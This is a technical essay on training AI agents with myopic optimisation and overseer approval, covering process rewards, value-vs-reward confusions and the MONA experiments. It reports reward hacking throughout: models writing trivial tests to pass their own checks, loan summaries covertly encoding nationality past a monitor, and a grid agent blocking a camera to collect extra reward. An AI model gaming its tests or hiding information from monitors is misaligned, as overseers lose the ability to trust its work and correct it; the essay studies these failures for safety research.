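The figure for raw step scores is from the first of five training rounds, because performance deteriorated in the later ones. Both repairs undid the damage, but even together they improved on the final-answer reward by less than one percentage point. These results are strong evidence against summing the raw scores, but much weaker evidence that the scores are useful once the sum is corrected.

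Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, also blame summing the step rewards. In one example, the first three steps of a solution described what to do and the next six did it, some of them incorrectly. The process reward model gave the opening steps high scores and the incorrect ones negative scores. Summation reinforced the opening steps and discouraged the rest, so the language model learned to describe solutions without carrying them out.

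Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the lowest score from the current step onwards. In the checklist example, this would give 0.45 for the thin checklist and 0.9 for the full one, whatever the padding scored. Later scores can still change the credit an earlier step receives, but only if they are low. Training with sums collapsed almost immediately, while training with minimums performed about as well as training on verified answers, in roughly 30% of the steps. Using minimums did not eliminate reward hacking, but including verified answers for a tenth of the problems reduced it further.

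Human scores can also reward a learner for going in a circle if it adds them up. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 39 people were asked to train virtual dogs to walk to a house by staying on a path and out of a garden. They scored single moves on a scale coded from −1 to +1. The researchers then added up the scores for a six-step circuit that ends where it begins. A dog that walked this circuit would end up no closer to the house but would earn +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants.

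Asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all, 92% of these people said yes, so they did not think that dogs ignore the future. They evidently used praise to mark a move as correct, not as a reward for the dog to accumulate. About half of them also praised the dog for staying on the path while it walked away from the house, which creates even easier circuits. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. They praised correct moves less as it improved, but 24 of them still gave the circuit a positive total on the last day, so tapering off praise reduces the problem but does not remove it. As Ho and colleagues note, the two readings of feedback can lead to different behaviour only if the learner gives weight to future feedback (γ > 0).

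*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how bad the result can be. In its example, the true reward is 0 in a waiting state, −1 per step in a halfway state and large at a goal. After each visit to the goal, the agent has to spend a long time in the waiting state before it can try again. Suppose the reward at the goal is 20, a full round takes about 100 steps, and the developers reward the halfway state with 1 per step because it is a valuable place to be. Under the developers' reward, the agent averages about 0.2 per step if it keeps going to the goal and 1 per step if it stays in the halfway state. It therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

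Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed share of value into the reward, however small, has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. They also show how the mixture can arise by accident. If people compare single steps by long-run value and a standard algorithm treats their comparisons as comparisons of reward, it learns the value function and outputs it as the reward. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder towards a key and then stayed on the top rung, where the learned reward was high. The proofs concern the three-state example, and the game is a single case, but both fit the pattern in the human and language-model experiments.

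### When the best action scores zero

Using advantages as rewards can be harmless, even though using values that way can be disastrous. Knox and colleagues prove that if the highest reward in every state is zero, as it is with optimal advantages, then always taking the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal for any discount factor γ.

No reward is positive, so no return can be positive. The agent can get a return of zero from any state by taking the best action at every step, so the optimal value of every state is zero. Therefore Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × 0 = r(s,a), and the immediate reward already ranks the actions correctly.

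The optimal advantage is Q* minus the value of acting optimally, so its maximum in each state is zero. Using it as a reward leaves the optimal policies of the original task unchanged, whatever γ the algorithm uses, so developers who mistake exact optimal advantages for rewards should still end up with the right policy. E-COACH relied instead on the fact that advantages measured against the agent's current policy average to zero. With optimal advantages, the later scores add up to zero only if the agent acts optimally from then on, so an agent that is still learning also penalises early actions for its later mistakes.

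Shifted approval works for the same reason as the theorem, and it is closely related to Ngo's conversion. Potential-based shaping, introduced by Andrew Ng and others in 1999, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where Φ is any function of the state. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) restates the proof that this lowers every optimal Q-value in a state by Φ(s), which leaves their order unchanged. If Φ(s) is the overseer's highest score in state s, adding the shaping term to Ngo's reward gives

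M(s,a) − γΦ(s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = M(s,a) − Φ(s)

which is shifted approval. For the thin checklist, −2.25 + 2.7 − 0.9 = −0.45, as in the table. A bonus that an agent can collect at every step does not have this form, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such bonuses can favour longer episodes or delay their end.

Shifting also seems easier, because it needs the highest score only in the current state. But an incomplete search for that score is still dangerous. If the developers overlook padding when they shift the scores after a thin checklist, the honest finish gets zero and padding gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Writing the thin checklist and then padding earns −0.45 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 1.8, more than the zero for the full checklist.

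Overseers and learned models do not produce exact advantages, and the theorem fails if the best score in a state is not zero. Suppose the assistant can also reread its instructions, which returns it to the same situation one step later. The exact advantage of rereading is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. Now suppose the overseer is too generous at this point and adds 0.2 to every score:

| First action | Exact advantage | Generous score |
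|---|---|---|
| Write a full checklist | 0 | 0.2 |
| Reread the instructions | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| Write a thin checklist | −0.45 | −0.25 |

Myopic training still favours the full checklist, because the generosity applies equally to all three actions. If training instead sums the scores over time, writing the full checklist earns 0.2 once, but rereading forever earns 0.11 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1.1, so the assistant never starts the report.

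Knox and colleagues found that such loops cause most of the problems with approximate advantages. When rewards are undiscounted and the best loop has a positive total, the agent never finishes, because each lap adds more reward. When every loop has a negative total, the agent finishes as soon as it reasonably can, even in tasks where it should continue. They therefore predicted that using the approximation as a reward would do worse than taking the highest-scoring action if loops were positive in tasks that should end or negative in tasks that should continue. Otherwise, they predicted it would do at least as well.

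An experiment tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, with simulated preferences and different amounts of data. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of those differences went in the predicted direction. In the other two, both methods were nearly optimal. The result supports the explanation well, but what determines the sign of the best loop remains unknown, so developers can't easily predict the direction of the errors' effect.

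The difficulty arises partly because preferences between clips of equal length do not determine the overall level of the scores. Adding 0.2 to every score changes none of the comparisons but may change a loop's total from negative to positive. Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for each further step, which moved the best score in each state closer to zero. When they instead shifted the scores so that the best was exactly zero, the difference between the two methods disappeared. They advise against shifting in practice, however, because it could change the optimal policy if people's preferences do reflect rewards. If the scores are advantages, it is simpler to take the highest-scoring action without summing the scores.

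### What the equivalence does and does not prove

Ngo used his formula to argue that myopic training makes no inherent difference to safety. Every myopic setup has an equivalent one that rewards long-run success, so in his view either kind of training could equally well produce an agent that plans ahead in dangerous ways.

Alex Turner objected that this proves too much. An approval function could assign each action a random number between 0 and 1 and keep those scores fixed. An agent that follows the scores behaves at random, but by Ngo's formula it is also optimal for some reward function. If that were enough to make an agent dangerous, random behaviour would be dangerous too. Every policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. Turner's own work on optimal policies suggests that most reward functions favour gaining power,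 but it does not follow that most policies seek power. Anyone arguing about the dangers of approval therefore has to consider how the overseer arrives at the scores.

Turner also noted that the equivalent reward may have to depend on actions as well as the states they lead to. Suppose the assistant could write the full checklist itself or copy an identical one from a colleague's private files, and the overseer gave writing it an approval of 0.9 and copying it 0.1. If both actions lead to the same state, a reward that depends only on states can't distinguish them. Ngo's reward can, because it includes M(s,a), but this means it is no longer a reward for outcomes in the usual sense.

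The objection defeats the argument from the formula alone. It is weaker against Ngo's further claim that approval must track long-run consequences for the agent to do well on long tasks, because random scores don't track those consequences and so wouldn't be useful.

The equivalence does show that setting γ to 0 doesn't rule out any behaviour by itself. If the overseer scored the thin checklist at 2.7, myopic training would teach the assistant to write it. All of the protection in the example comes from the overseer's score of 0.45, and the converted reward preserves that protection only because its −2.25 penalty comes from the overseer's scores. Developers who wrote a reward for the task from scratch would have no reason to include such a penalty unless they already knew about the padding.

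Even when approval and reward give the same optimal policy, errors in them have different effects. Under myopic training, an error of 0.1 in one approval score changes that action's score relative to the others by 0.1. Xu shows that errors of up to 0.1 in a reward function can shift the optimal Q-values by up to 0.1 ÷ (1 − γ), or 1 at γ = 0.9, because the errors can accumulate over successive steps.

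The converted reward is also harder to learn from, since the agent has to work out by trial and error what the overseer's scores would have told it directly. Ngo accepted that myopic training would do better in this respect. He thought ordinary training would become worthwhile if the overseer also noticed when earlier scores had been wrong and gave extra reward to compensate. An overseer who recognized the padding would give no extra reward for the thin checklist, but one who was still fooled would conclude that 0.45 had been 2.25 too low, and adding the difference would teach the assistant to write thin checklists.

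## Whose value function it is, and how good a policy it yields

The overseer who gave the thin checklist 0.45 assumed that the assistant would finish the report honestly. Every score for long-run merit depends on the behaviour the overseer assumes will follow, which is the score's reference policy. Overseers may assume the best possible behaviour, what they would do themselves if they took over, or what the agent currently does, and the choice affects how good a policy the agent can learn.

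The maze is small enough to show the difference. Its left-hand boxes hold 0 and 4, and its right-hand boxes hold 2 and 3. Suppose that the overseer can work out correct scores at leisure but, when walking the maze, has no time to compare the boxes and tosses a coin at each junction. The untrained agent tosses coins too. If training makes the agent take the highest-scoring action everywhere, the results are:

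| Behaviour assumed after the first turn | Score for left | Score for right | Agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best possible | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| The overseer's own | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| The agent's current behaviour, rescored as it learns | 2, rising to 4 | 2.5, rising to 3 | 4 |

Every score in the table is correct for the policy it assumes, but the agent in the middle row still misses a quarter of the available reward.

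### The best possible behaviour

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem for each of the first two rows in *MONA*. In both, approval is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state under the reference policy, which makes it a Q-value. If the reference policy is optimal, approval equals Q*, and they prove that always taking the action with the highest approval is also optimal.

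To prove it, let π(s) be the action with the highest Q* in state s. The optimal value of a state is the value of its best action, so

V*(s) = Q*(s,π(s)) = E[r₁ + γV*(s₁)] = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V*(s₂)] = …

where each step applies the same equation to the next state. If the task ends, or if γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the remaining V* term shrinks to nothing. What is left is the sum of discounted rewards that the agent collects by following π, so its expected return is V*.

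Farquhar and colleagues call this an "existence proof" that myopic training can find an optimal policy. But to give these scores, the overseer must know Q*, which means having already solved the task. The scores can also mislead an agent that can't act optimally later, because they are based on optimal later actions. If the agent's camera cannot tell the boxes apart, it will open one at random no matter how it is trained. Scores of 4 for left and 3 for right then send it left, where it averages 2, when it would have averaged 2.5 by turning right.

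### The overseer's own behaviour

The second theorem makes a weaker assumption, that the overseer knows how well things would go if they took over after the agent's action. The agent then does at least as well as the overseer would from every state.

Write Vᴴ and Qᴴ for the values under the human overseer's policy, and let π(s) be the action with the highest Qᴴ. Vᴴ(s) is an average of the Qᴴ-values in that state, and the highest of them cannot be below the average. Therefore

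Vᴴ(s) ≤ Qᴴ(s,π(s)) = E[r₁ + γVᴴ(s₁)] ≤ E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²Vᴴ(s₂)] ≤ …

and the chain ends at the agent's own expected return. Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as a one-step improvement on the overseer, compared with the "0-step" improvement of an agent that merely imitates.

In the maze, the coin-tossing overseer averages 2.25, while the agent gets 3 because it makes every choice as carefully as the overseer scores it. But the agent never turns left, where it would have gotten 4. The overseer correctly scores that turn at 2, because it would choose wrongly at the left-hand junction half the time. The agent can therefore fail to learn a plan that works only if it departs from the overseer's habits twice in a row, even when the overseer makes no mistake in its scoring.

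A second round of scoring would help. If the overseer takes the trained agent's behaviour as the reference policy, left is worth 4 and right is worth 3, so the next agent goes left and gets 4. Sutton and Barto's textbook calls repeating this process policy iteration, and in a finite task with exact scores it reaches an optimal policy. The overseer then has to judge how well a policy better than their own would do, which is harder than asking what they would do themselves.

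Lengthening the training horizon slightly, so that the agent also learns from the next few rewards, may not help either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that considers only the next reward takes the best path, worth 91, while one that considers two rewards ends up with −91.

### The agent's current behaviour

When the reference policy is the agent's current policy, approval supplies the weight that the policy gradient requires, and training moves the policy toward higher reward on average. But the scores soon go out of date. At the start, turning right first is worth 2.5 and turning left is worth 2. Once the agent opens the better box three times in four at either junction, left is worth 3 and right only 2.75, so the overseer must have reversed the ranking by then. If the overseer keeps the original scores, the agent learns to turn right first and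 ends up with 3.

The guarantee is also weaker, because policy-gradient training may reach a local optimum that need not match any known standard, such as the overseer's own performance. And the overseer has to know what the agent's current policy would do in situations several steps ahead.

### What small errors can cost

The two theorems require exact scores. Suppose instead that every score is within ε of Q*. Let a* be the best action in some state and b the action with the highest score. Then

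Q*(s,b) ≥ M(s,b) − ε ≥ M(s,a*) − ε ≥ Q*(s,a*) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because no score is off by more than ε, and the middle one because b has the highest score. One choice therefore costs at most 2ε. The agent makes such a choice at every step, though, and the costs add up. Let L be the largest difference, over all states, between the optimal value and the value of the agent's policy. In any state, the difference is at most the cost of the current choice plus the discounted difference in the next state:

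L ≤ 2ε + γL, and so L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor by which the developers judge performance on the task. Training itself still uses γ = 0.

If the overseer's scores are wrong by ε = 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the agent's loss in return can be as large as 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20. If the reward per step is at most 1, the maximum return is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. So an error of a thousandth of the maximum return can reduce the agent's return by a fifth of that maximum.

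The loss can be as large as the bound allows. For example, suppose a task has a single situation that repeats forever and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, their Q*-values are 100 and 0.8 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.8. If the overseer gives both actions 99.9, each score is off by only 0.1, but the agent may choose the worse action every time and get a return of 80 instead of 100.

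Such bad luck requires errors that mislead the agent at every step. The total loss is the discounted sum of the losses from individual choices, so if the same errors misled the agent at only one step in twenty, evenly spread, the total loss would be about 1. Errors that affect all the actions in a situation equally still cause no loss. The overseer needs to be able to distinguish two actions whose long-run values differ by 0.2 when both are close to 100.

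Errors in rewards also accumulate under ordinary RL, as Xu showed, and they can distort a comparison between two policies by the same 2ε/(1 − γ). But an error of 0.1 is a tenth of the range for rewards between 0 and 1, and only a thousandth of the range for long-run scores between 0 and 100. The worst case therefore gives no reason to think approval tolerates error better than reward does. A case for approval must depend on which errors overseers actually make and which of those errors training finds.

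A similar calculation shows that errors in the overseer's scores weaken the one-step improvement. If the scores are within ε of Qᴴ, the agent's return can fall below the overseer's by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), so an imprecise overseer may train an agent that does worse than the overseer would.

### Regret and preferences

When people compare two clips of behaviour instead of giving scores, what their answers mean again depends on the reference policy. If they go by total reward, as developers usually assume, the probability that someone prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

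logistic(reward₁ − reward₂), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

so clips with equal reward are a toss-up. The regret model, which Knox and colleagues defend, replaces reward with regret. The regret of an action is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), the optimal advantage with its sign reversed, and the regret of a clip is the sum over its actions:

logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

The two clips have equal reward but regrets of 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the one with the optimal moves.

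If outcomes are deterministic and rewards are undiscounted, the regrets in a clip add up to V*(start) − (reward in the clip + V*(end)). Someone who judges by regret therefore considers where the clip began and what its last state makes possible. When outcomes are partly random, regret doesn't depend on luck, so a driver who runs a red light and gets through safely has the same regret as one who causes a crash. The two models agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also notes.

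Each comparison in the chatbot training that Knox and colleagues reinterpret covers a single turn, so both models lead to the same learned scores and the same code. Only the interpretation of the scores differs. Under the regret model, each score is an advantage that already takes later turns into account, and the chatbot maximises it one turn at a time.

Suppose a user has mentioned two contracts and asks for help with "the contract." One reply guesses which one the user means, and another asks. A rater may prefer the guess when considering only this turn, but the question when considering how the conversation will continue. Under the regret interpretation, chatbot developers have already been using a form of foresight approval. The optimality theorem then applies, but only to the extent that raters know how well the conversation could go.

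Some evidence supports the regret model. It fit a set of human preferences better, and it needed fewer comparisons to learn from, whether the preferences were human or simulated. Knox and colleagues don't claim that it describes everyone. For chatbots, they offer a more consistent interpretation of the method but don't test how raters think. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a training method on the same interpretation, arguing that people judge a response against alternatives they imagine.

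Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that people may not know the optimal policy and so cannot estimate regret. They assume instead that viewers extrapolate from the behaviour in front of them. A clip's score is its reward up to the last step, plus a rough estimate of the Q-value of its last action under the policy that produced the clip. Their algorithm collects new comparisons as that policy changes, as the maze table's row for the agent's current behaviour requires. It outperformed competing algorithms in most tests on simulated robots and a language model, but those tests compare algorithms and don't settle which policy people have in mind.

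The distinction can reverse a preference. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) separates the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, from the shortfall of the policy that actually acted, which uses that policy's own Q-value in place of Q*. For a rat that will toss a coin at the second junction, the first turn looks like this:

| Measure | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −1 |
| Shortfall of the coin-tossing rat | −2 | −1.5 |

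Someone who judges the turn in isolation prefers left, while someone who expects this rat to keep behaving as it has prefers right. If an algorithm assumes the first kind of judgment but receives the second, it learns the wrong turn even though the answers are sensible.

### The dispute over cost

Whichever reference policy overseers use, they have to predict what an action will lead to. Ngo considered this a severe handicap. An overseer who rewards outcomes only needs to recognise a good result, and training identifies which actions led to it. To give foresight approval, however, the overseer has to understand in advance every mechanism that the agent is supposed to use. Ngo thought this requires an overseer more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more.

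Ngo's main example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A few lines of code can determine who won a game of Go. Ngo estimated that the project would have taken years or decades longer if its developers had needed to understand the merits of each move before they could train the program to make it. Everyday tasks raise the same difficulty. When an agent sends an email, an overseer using ordinary RL can wait for the reply before giving a high or low reward, but an overseer giving foresight approval has to judge the email without seeing the reply.

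Farquhar and colleagues accept that systems trained with MONA may perform worse. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant only afterwards. Human overseers would have scored it low. That score could even have been correct if the overseers were judging the move by how they would have continued the game themselves, and would have missed the follow-up. The move would then be like the left turn in the maze. Because of this possible loss of performance, and because they considered the dangers of current systems limited, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They proposed it for later systems whose strategies people cannot evaluate.

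Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, replied to Ngo that some consequences take decades to appear, so somebody has to predict them under any method. Shah would rather leave that to an overseer than to an agent whose idea of a good outcome nobody has verified. Ngo agreed that very long plans always require prediction.

Shah's other answer was that the overseer can be a person assisted by AI. In amplification, a person divides a difficult question into parts, gives the parts to copies of an AI system and combines the answers. In debate, two copies argue against each other before a judge, and the judge and one debater can together oversee the other debater. Such an overseer may be far too slow to do the agent's job, yet still judge its actions better than the agent can. The agent could then be superhuman and still be weaker than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues add that developers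 could use a prediction market or an entire research project to determine a score, since they can delay training until they have the answer.

Shah acknowledged, however, that myopic training probably offers little advantage over ordinary RL if developers want an agent to surpass even the assisted overseer. Ngo expected debates about actions to go much better if the judge could refer to later outcomes. He also said he would think better of myopic training if passing credit back over long periods turned out to be a major bottleneck for ordinary RL.

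An overseer who judges better than they act can train an agent that outperforms them, so Ngo's requirement of a more intelligent overseer is too strong as a general rule. But this one-step improvement may stop well short of the optimum, and going further requires someone who can evaluate a policy they could not have produced. Who is right therefore depends largely on how well AI systems can judge the merit of a next step.

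### How well models judge a next step

The best evidence comes from AI research, where knowing which experiments are worth running is usually called "taste". In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended machine-learning problems. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed coding agent did the programming. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best attempt on each problem served as the standard for comparison.

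Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard. It used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is strong evidence that models can choose next steps better than experts under favourable conditions. The problems were fixed in advance and each experiment soon returned a reliable score, so the model could correct a poor choice in the next experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been given the scoring method. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant.

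Foresight approval is closer to another of their tests, in which models predicted an experiment's score before seeing it. Over 1,173 experiments, the models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows. The models can evidently predict part of an experiment's result, but much of it can still be learned only by running the experiment.

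Comparisons with people also depend on which human decisions researchers choose. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher was about to take a detour. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A second model, which knew how the session had ended, judged the proposals. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the human's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model with that record could help an overseer catch poor steps but might mislead one who was about to approve a good step.

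Models are worse judges when no result is available to show which option was better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. It agreed on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that addressed the same question. Approval training depends on comparisons like those 18, between alternative actions in one situation, although 18 pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. The researchers' preferences are also an uncertain standard, since the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed their disagreements.

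*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to the end of 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals reached 18% of the human level on a measure of how well their ideas matched the published ones. This measure can miss good ideas that nobody went on to publish, but expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from models also rated the models' work below the human papers, most of all for its chance of success. The tested models included small, fast ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the gap may be narrower for the strongest systems.

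Shah's proposal requires an assisted, slower overseer to judge better than the agent, not models to beat experts, and the evidence that such an overseer does so is thin. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.0 used computing time more efficiently the more it thought. In the most demanding version, it had to keep thinking while experiments ran. It was then 1.38 times as efficient as at its normal maximum and cost 53% more, but the 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement.

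Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested more directly how well models judge experiments before they are run. Six leading models read recent papers on language technology, proposed five small experiments for each, predicted the results and ranked the experiments by how much they were worth pursuing. A separate agent then attempted all 415, including those ranked last. A model's top-ranked experiment was also the AI auditors' top choice more often than chance would predict, but Kanke could not show that using the ranking was better than picking the experiment the model had proposed first. The proposing models had also studied the code or searched the literature, alone or in teams, but their predictions were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five proposals.

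## What the agent is no longer trained to influence

An agent trained on foresight approval performs worse whenever the overseer predicts badly. The benefit is that training no longer reinforces an action because of what happens later. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published MONA in January 2025, with experiments on what developers gain from this tradeoff.

### Where the foresight comes from

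MONA trains each step on its immediate reward, r₁, plus the overseer's foresight approval, rᴬ, which covers whatever the overseer expects to follow. Together they make up the score M(s,a). For an action a in state s, the two kinds of training maximise:

Ordinary RL: E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

MONA: E[r₁ + rᴬ(s,a)]

In actor-critic terms, rᴬ replaces γV(s′). Farquhar and colleagues call foresight learned from later rewards "foresight-via-optimization" and foresight supplied by the overseer "foresight-via-reward". Either can produce an agent that carries out long plans, but foresight-via-reward reinforces only steps that look worthwhile to the overseer.

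The change to the training code is small. Developers let the agent work through the whole task as usual, split the record into one-step episodes, add the approval scores, and give the episodes to a standard policy-gradient algorithm.

Scoring every step does not prevent multi-step reward hacking if the agent is still trained to maximise the sum of the scores. In Filan's (2025) interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, noted that "process supervision" once meant something close to MONA. Today it usually means rewarding individual steps and still optimising their sum.

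### Incentives in a causal diagram

Farquhar and colleagues make the difference precise with a causal influence diagram, a graph in which an arrow runs from each quantity to whatever it directly affects. The action a affects the next state s₁, which affects s₂, and so on, and each state affects the reward at that step. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. Tom Everitt and others proved in 2021 that this incentive exists exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the action, through the quantity, to something included in the training objective.

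Under ordinary RL, the objective counts every later reward, so there are chains of any length:

a → s₁ → s₂ → … → sₖ → rₖ

The agent therefore has a control incentive on all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only two chains end in something that counts:

a → s₁ → r₁ and a → s₁ → rᴬ

The incentive covers the state that the action immediately produces, the reward for that step and the approval, and nothing after them.

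The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from leaving later rewards out of the objective. The diagram is useful mainly because it shows the assumption that no arrow runs from later states into rᴬ. If the overseer waited to see s₂ before scoring the action, the chain a → s₁ → s₂ → rᴬ would restore the agent's incentive to influence s₂. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making the action look better to the overseer than it is.

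An agent with no incentive to influence later states still affects them through its actions, but how it affects them makes no difference to its training. If the overseer gave the thin and the full checklist the same score, MONA would reinforce neither over the other, and the assistant would keep whatever habit it started with.

### Tests for one's own code

The first experiment implements the checklist problem. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten unit tests, each pairing an input with the expected output, and then wrote the code. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's reward was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The setup represents tasks in which developers must rely on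 an AI system for part of its own evaluation.

Both methods received the same scores, and ordinary RL differed only in crediting the tests with the code's later score. The results can therefore be attributed to that difference rather than to better supervision under MONA.

Across ten random seeds, models trained with ordinary RL learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. In one problem, the code had to remove repeated neighbours from a list. The model repeatedly tested the empty list, then wrote a function that always returns an empty list. Models trained with ordinary RL got a higher observed return than those trained with MONA, but their code did worse on held-out tests they had not written.

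The weights explain why trivial tests raised the reward. The score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the code, so perfect tests added about 0.1, whereas passing all the tests instead of half added 0.5. Each character of code also reduced the reward by 0.002. The function that returns an empty list has about 35 characters and loses 0.07, while a real solution of 200 characters loses 0.4. Ordinary RL credits all these gains to the trivial tests that made them possible.

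It is less clear why MONA produced good tests. Filan pointed out that trivial tests are correct and are the shortest and simplest to write, so a score for correctness alone should not discourage them. Lindner agreed that with such a score, MONA's tests would depend on what the model tended to write at the start. He thought the scoring model had probably also given higher scores to more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not run a version that ruled this out. Lindner defended the setup as a fair imitation of human overseers, who would find ten copies of the same test strange even if they did not see the purpose.

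That seems reasonable, but it means that MONA's good tests may be partly due to a preference in the scoring model that nobody specified. Credit from the code more clearly explains the trivial tests under ordinary RL, because the same scoring model, with the same preference, failed to prevent them once that credit reached the tests.

The starting model also matters. Gemini already solved such problems so well that training had little to improve, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They believe this affected which strategies it tried. In early versions of the experiment, the model hardly ever tried to game the tests, and both methods produced good behavior, because ordinary RL can reinforce a hack only after the agent has come across it. In the final version, the model tried trivial tests under both methods, but only ordinary RL reinforced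 them enough for the model to adopt them.

### Loan decisions and a forbidden clue

In the second experiment, the same model read an invented loan application, summarised it, and then accepted or rejected the loan while seeing only the summary. The developers did not want nationality to affect the decision, so a monitor, again a fixed language model, penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The reward for the decision was 1 if it matched the correct label and −1 otherwise.

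The researchers built the data so that nationality would be tempting to use. They first labelled each application by whether income exceeded expenses, then reversed a random 30% of the labels, and finally assigned nationalities to match the labels. Cash flow therefore gave the right answer for 70% of applications and nationality for all of them. The average decision reward for each way of deciding follows from the design:

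| Basis for the decision | Original applications | Nationality swapped, all else unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nationality | 1 | −1 |

The last column shows the results of a causal test in which the researchers swap the applicant's nationality. An agent that ignores nationality loses no points, while one that relies on it entirely loses 2 points per application.

Over five seeds, ordinary RL came close to a perfect score, well above the 0.4 possible without information about nationality, but its reward fell sharply after the swap. MONA reached about 0.4, and the swap did not affect it. The monitor flagged almost nothing in either case, with average scores below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under ordinary RL, the summaries conveyed nationality through subtle differences in wording, without mentioning it.

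The penalty does not seem to have taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned extra reward, and the results were almost the same. They suspect that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality in a loan decision, so a less visible way of conveying it was easier to learn. Credit from the second step was enough to teach the model to pass on the information in the first step, with or without a penalty for saying it openly.

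MONA removes the reward for putting the clue into the summary, but the second step still earns reward for using any clue it finds there. Filan asked why the two steps did not come to rely on an accidental clue, since a summary might well vary slightly with the applicant's nationality. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak or the model not good enough at picking up such traces, and he thought stronger training might still produce the effect. Accidental clues are most likely when the hidden information is simple, such as which of two nationalities an applicant has, and much less likely when an agent would need to convey something complicated.

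The task also made it easier for MONA to do well. The first step's score didn't reward the model for including useful facts, although the later decision depended on them. According to Lindner, the model usually repeated everything that seemed relevant anyway, because each application contained only five to ten relevant facts and the summaries could be any length. He expected performance to drop with long applications and short summaries, unless the overseer also scored how informative the summary was. In both language-model experiments, the scores for the tests and summaries served as foresight approval, with no separate forecast from an overseer. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about cutting off credit from later steps than about replacing it with good judgement.

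### Blocking the camera

The third experiment was simpler but allowed much longer plans. An agent moved around a four-by-four grid and could push two boxes towards a hole in one corner. A camera observed the hole and ended the episode when a box fell in. The developers wanted only one box in the hole, but the agent received a reward of 1 for each box and a penalty of 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. If the agent first blocked the camera's view with one box, the episode continued after the other fell in, and the agent could then push in the blocking box as well. Since the penalty for all 50 steps was only 0.5, pushing in the second box always increased the total reward if the agent could do so in time.

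To simulate an overseer, the researchers computed a policy that pushes in exactly one box by the best route. Approval for an action was the reward this policy would collect after that action. Blocking the camera did not increase approval, because the one-box policy would still stop after one box.

This is approval based on the overseer's own behaviour. In the maze it made the agent miss a good plan, but here it protects against the hack, because the overseer would not carry it out and so assigns no value to preparing for it.

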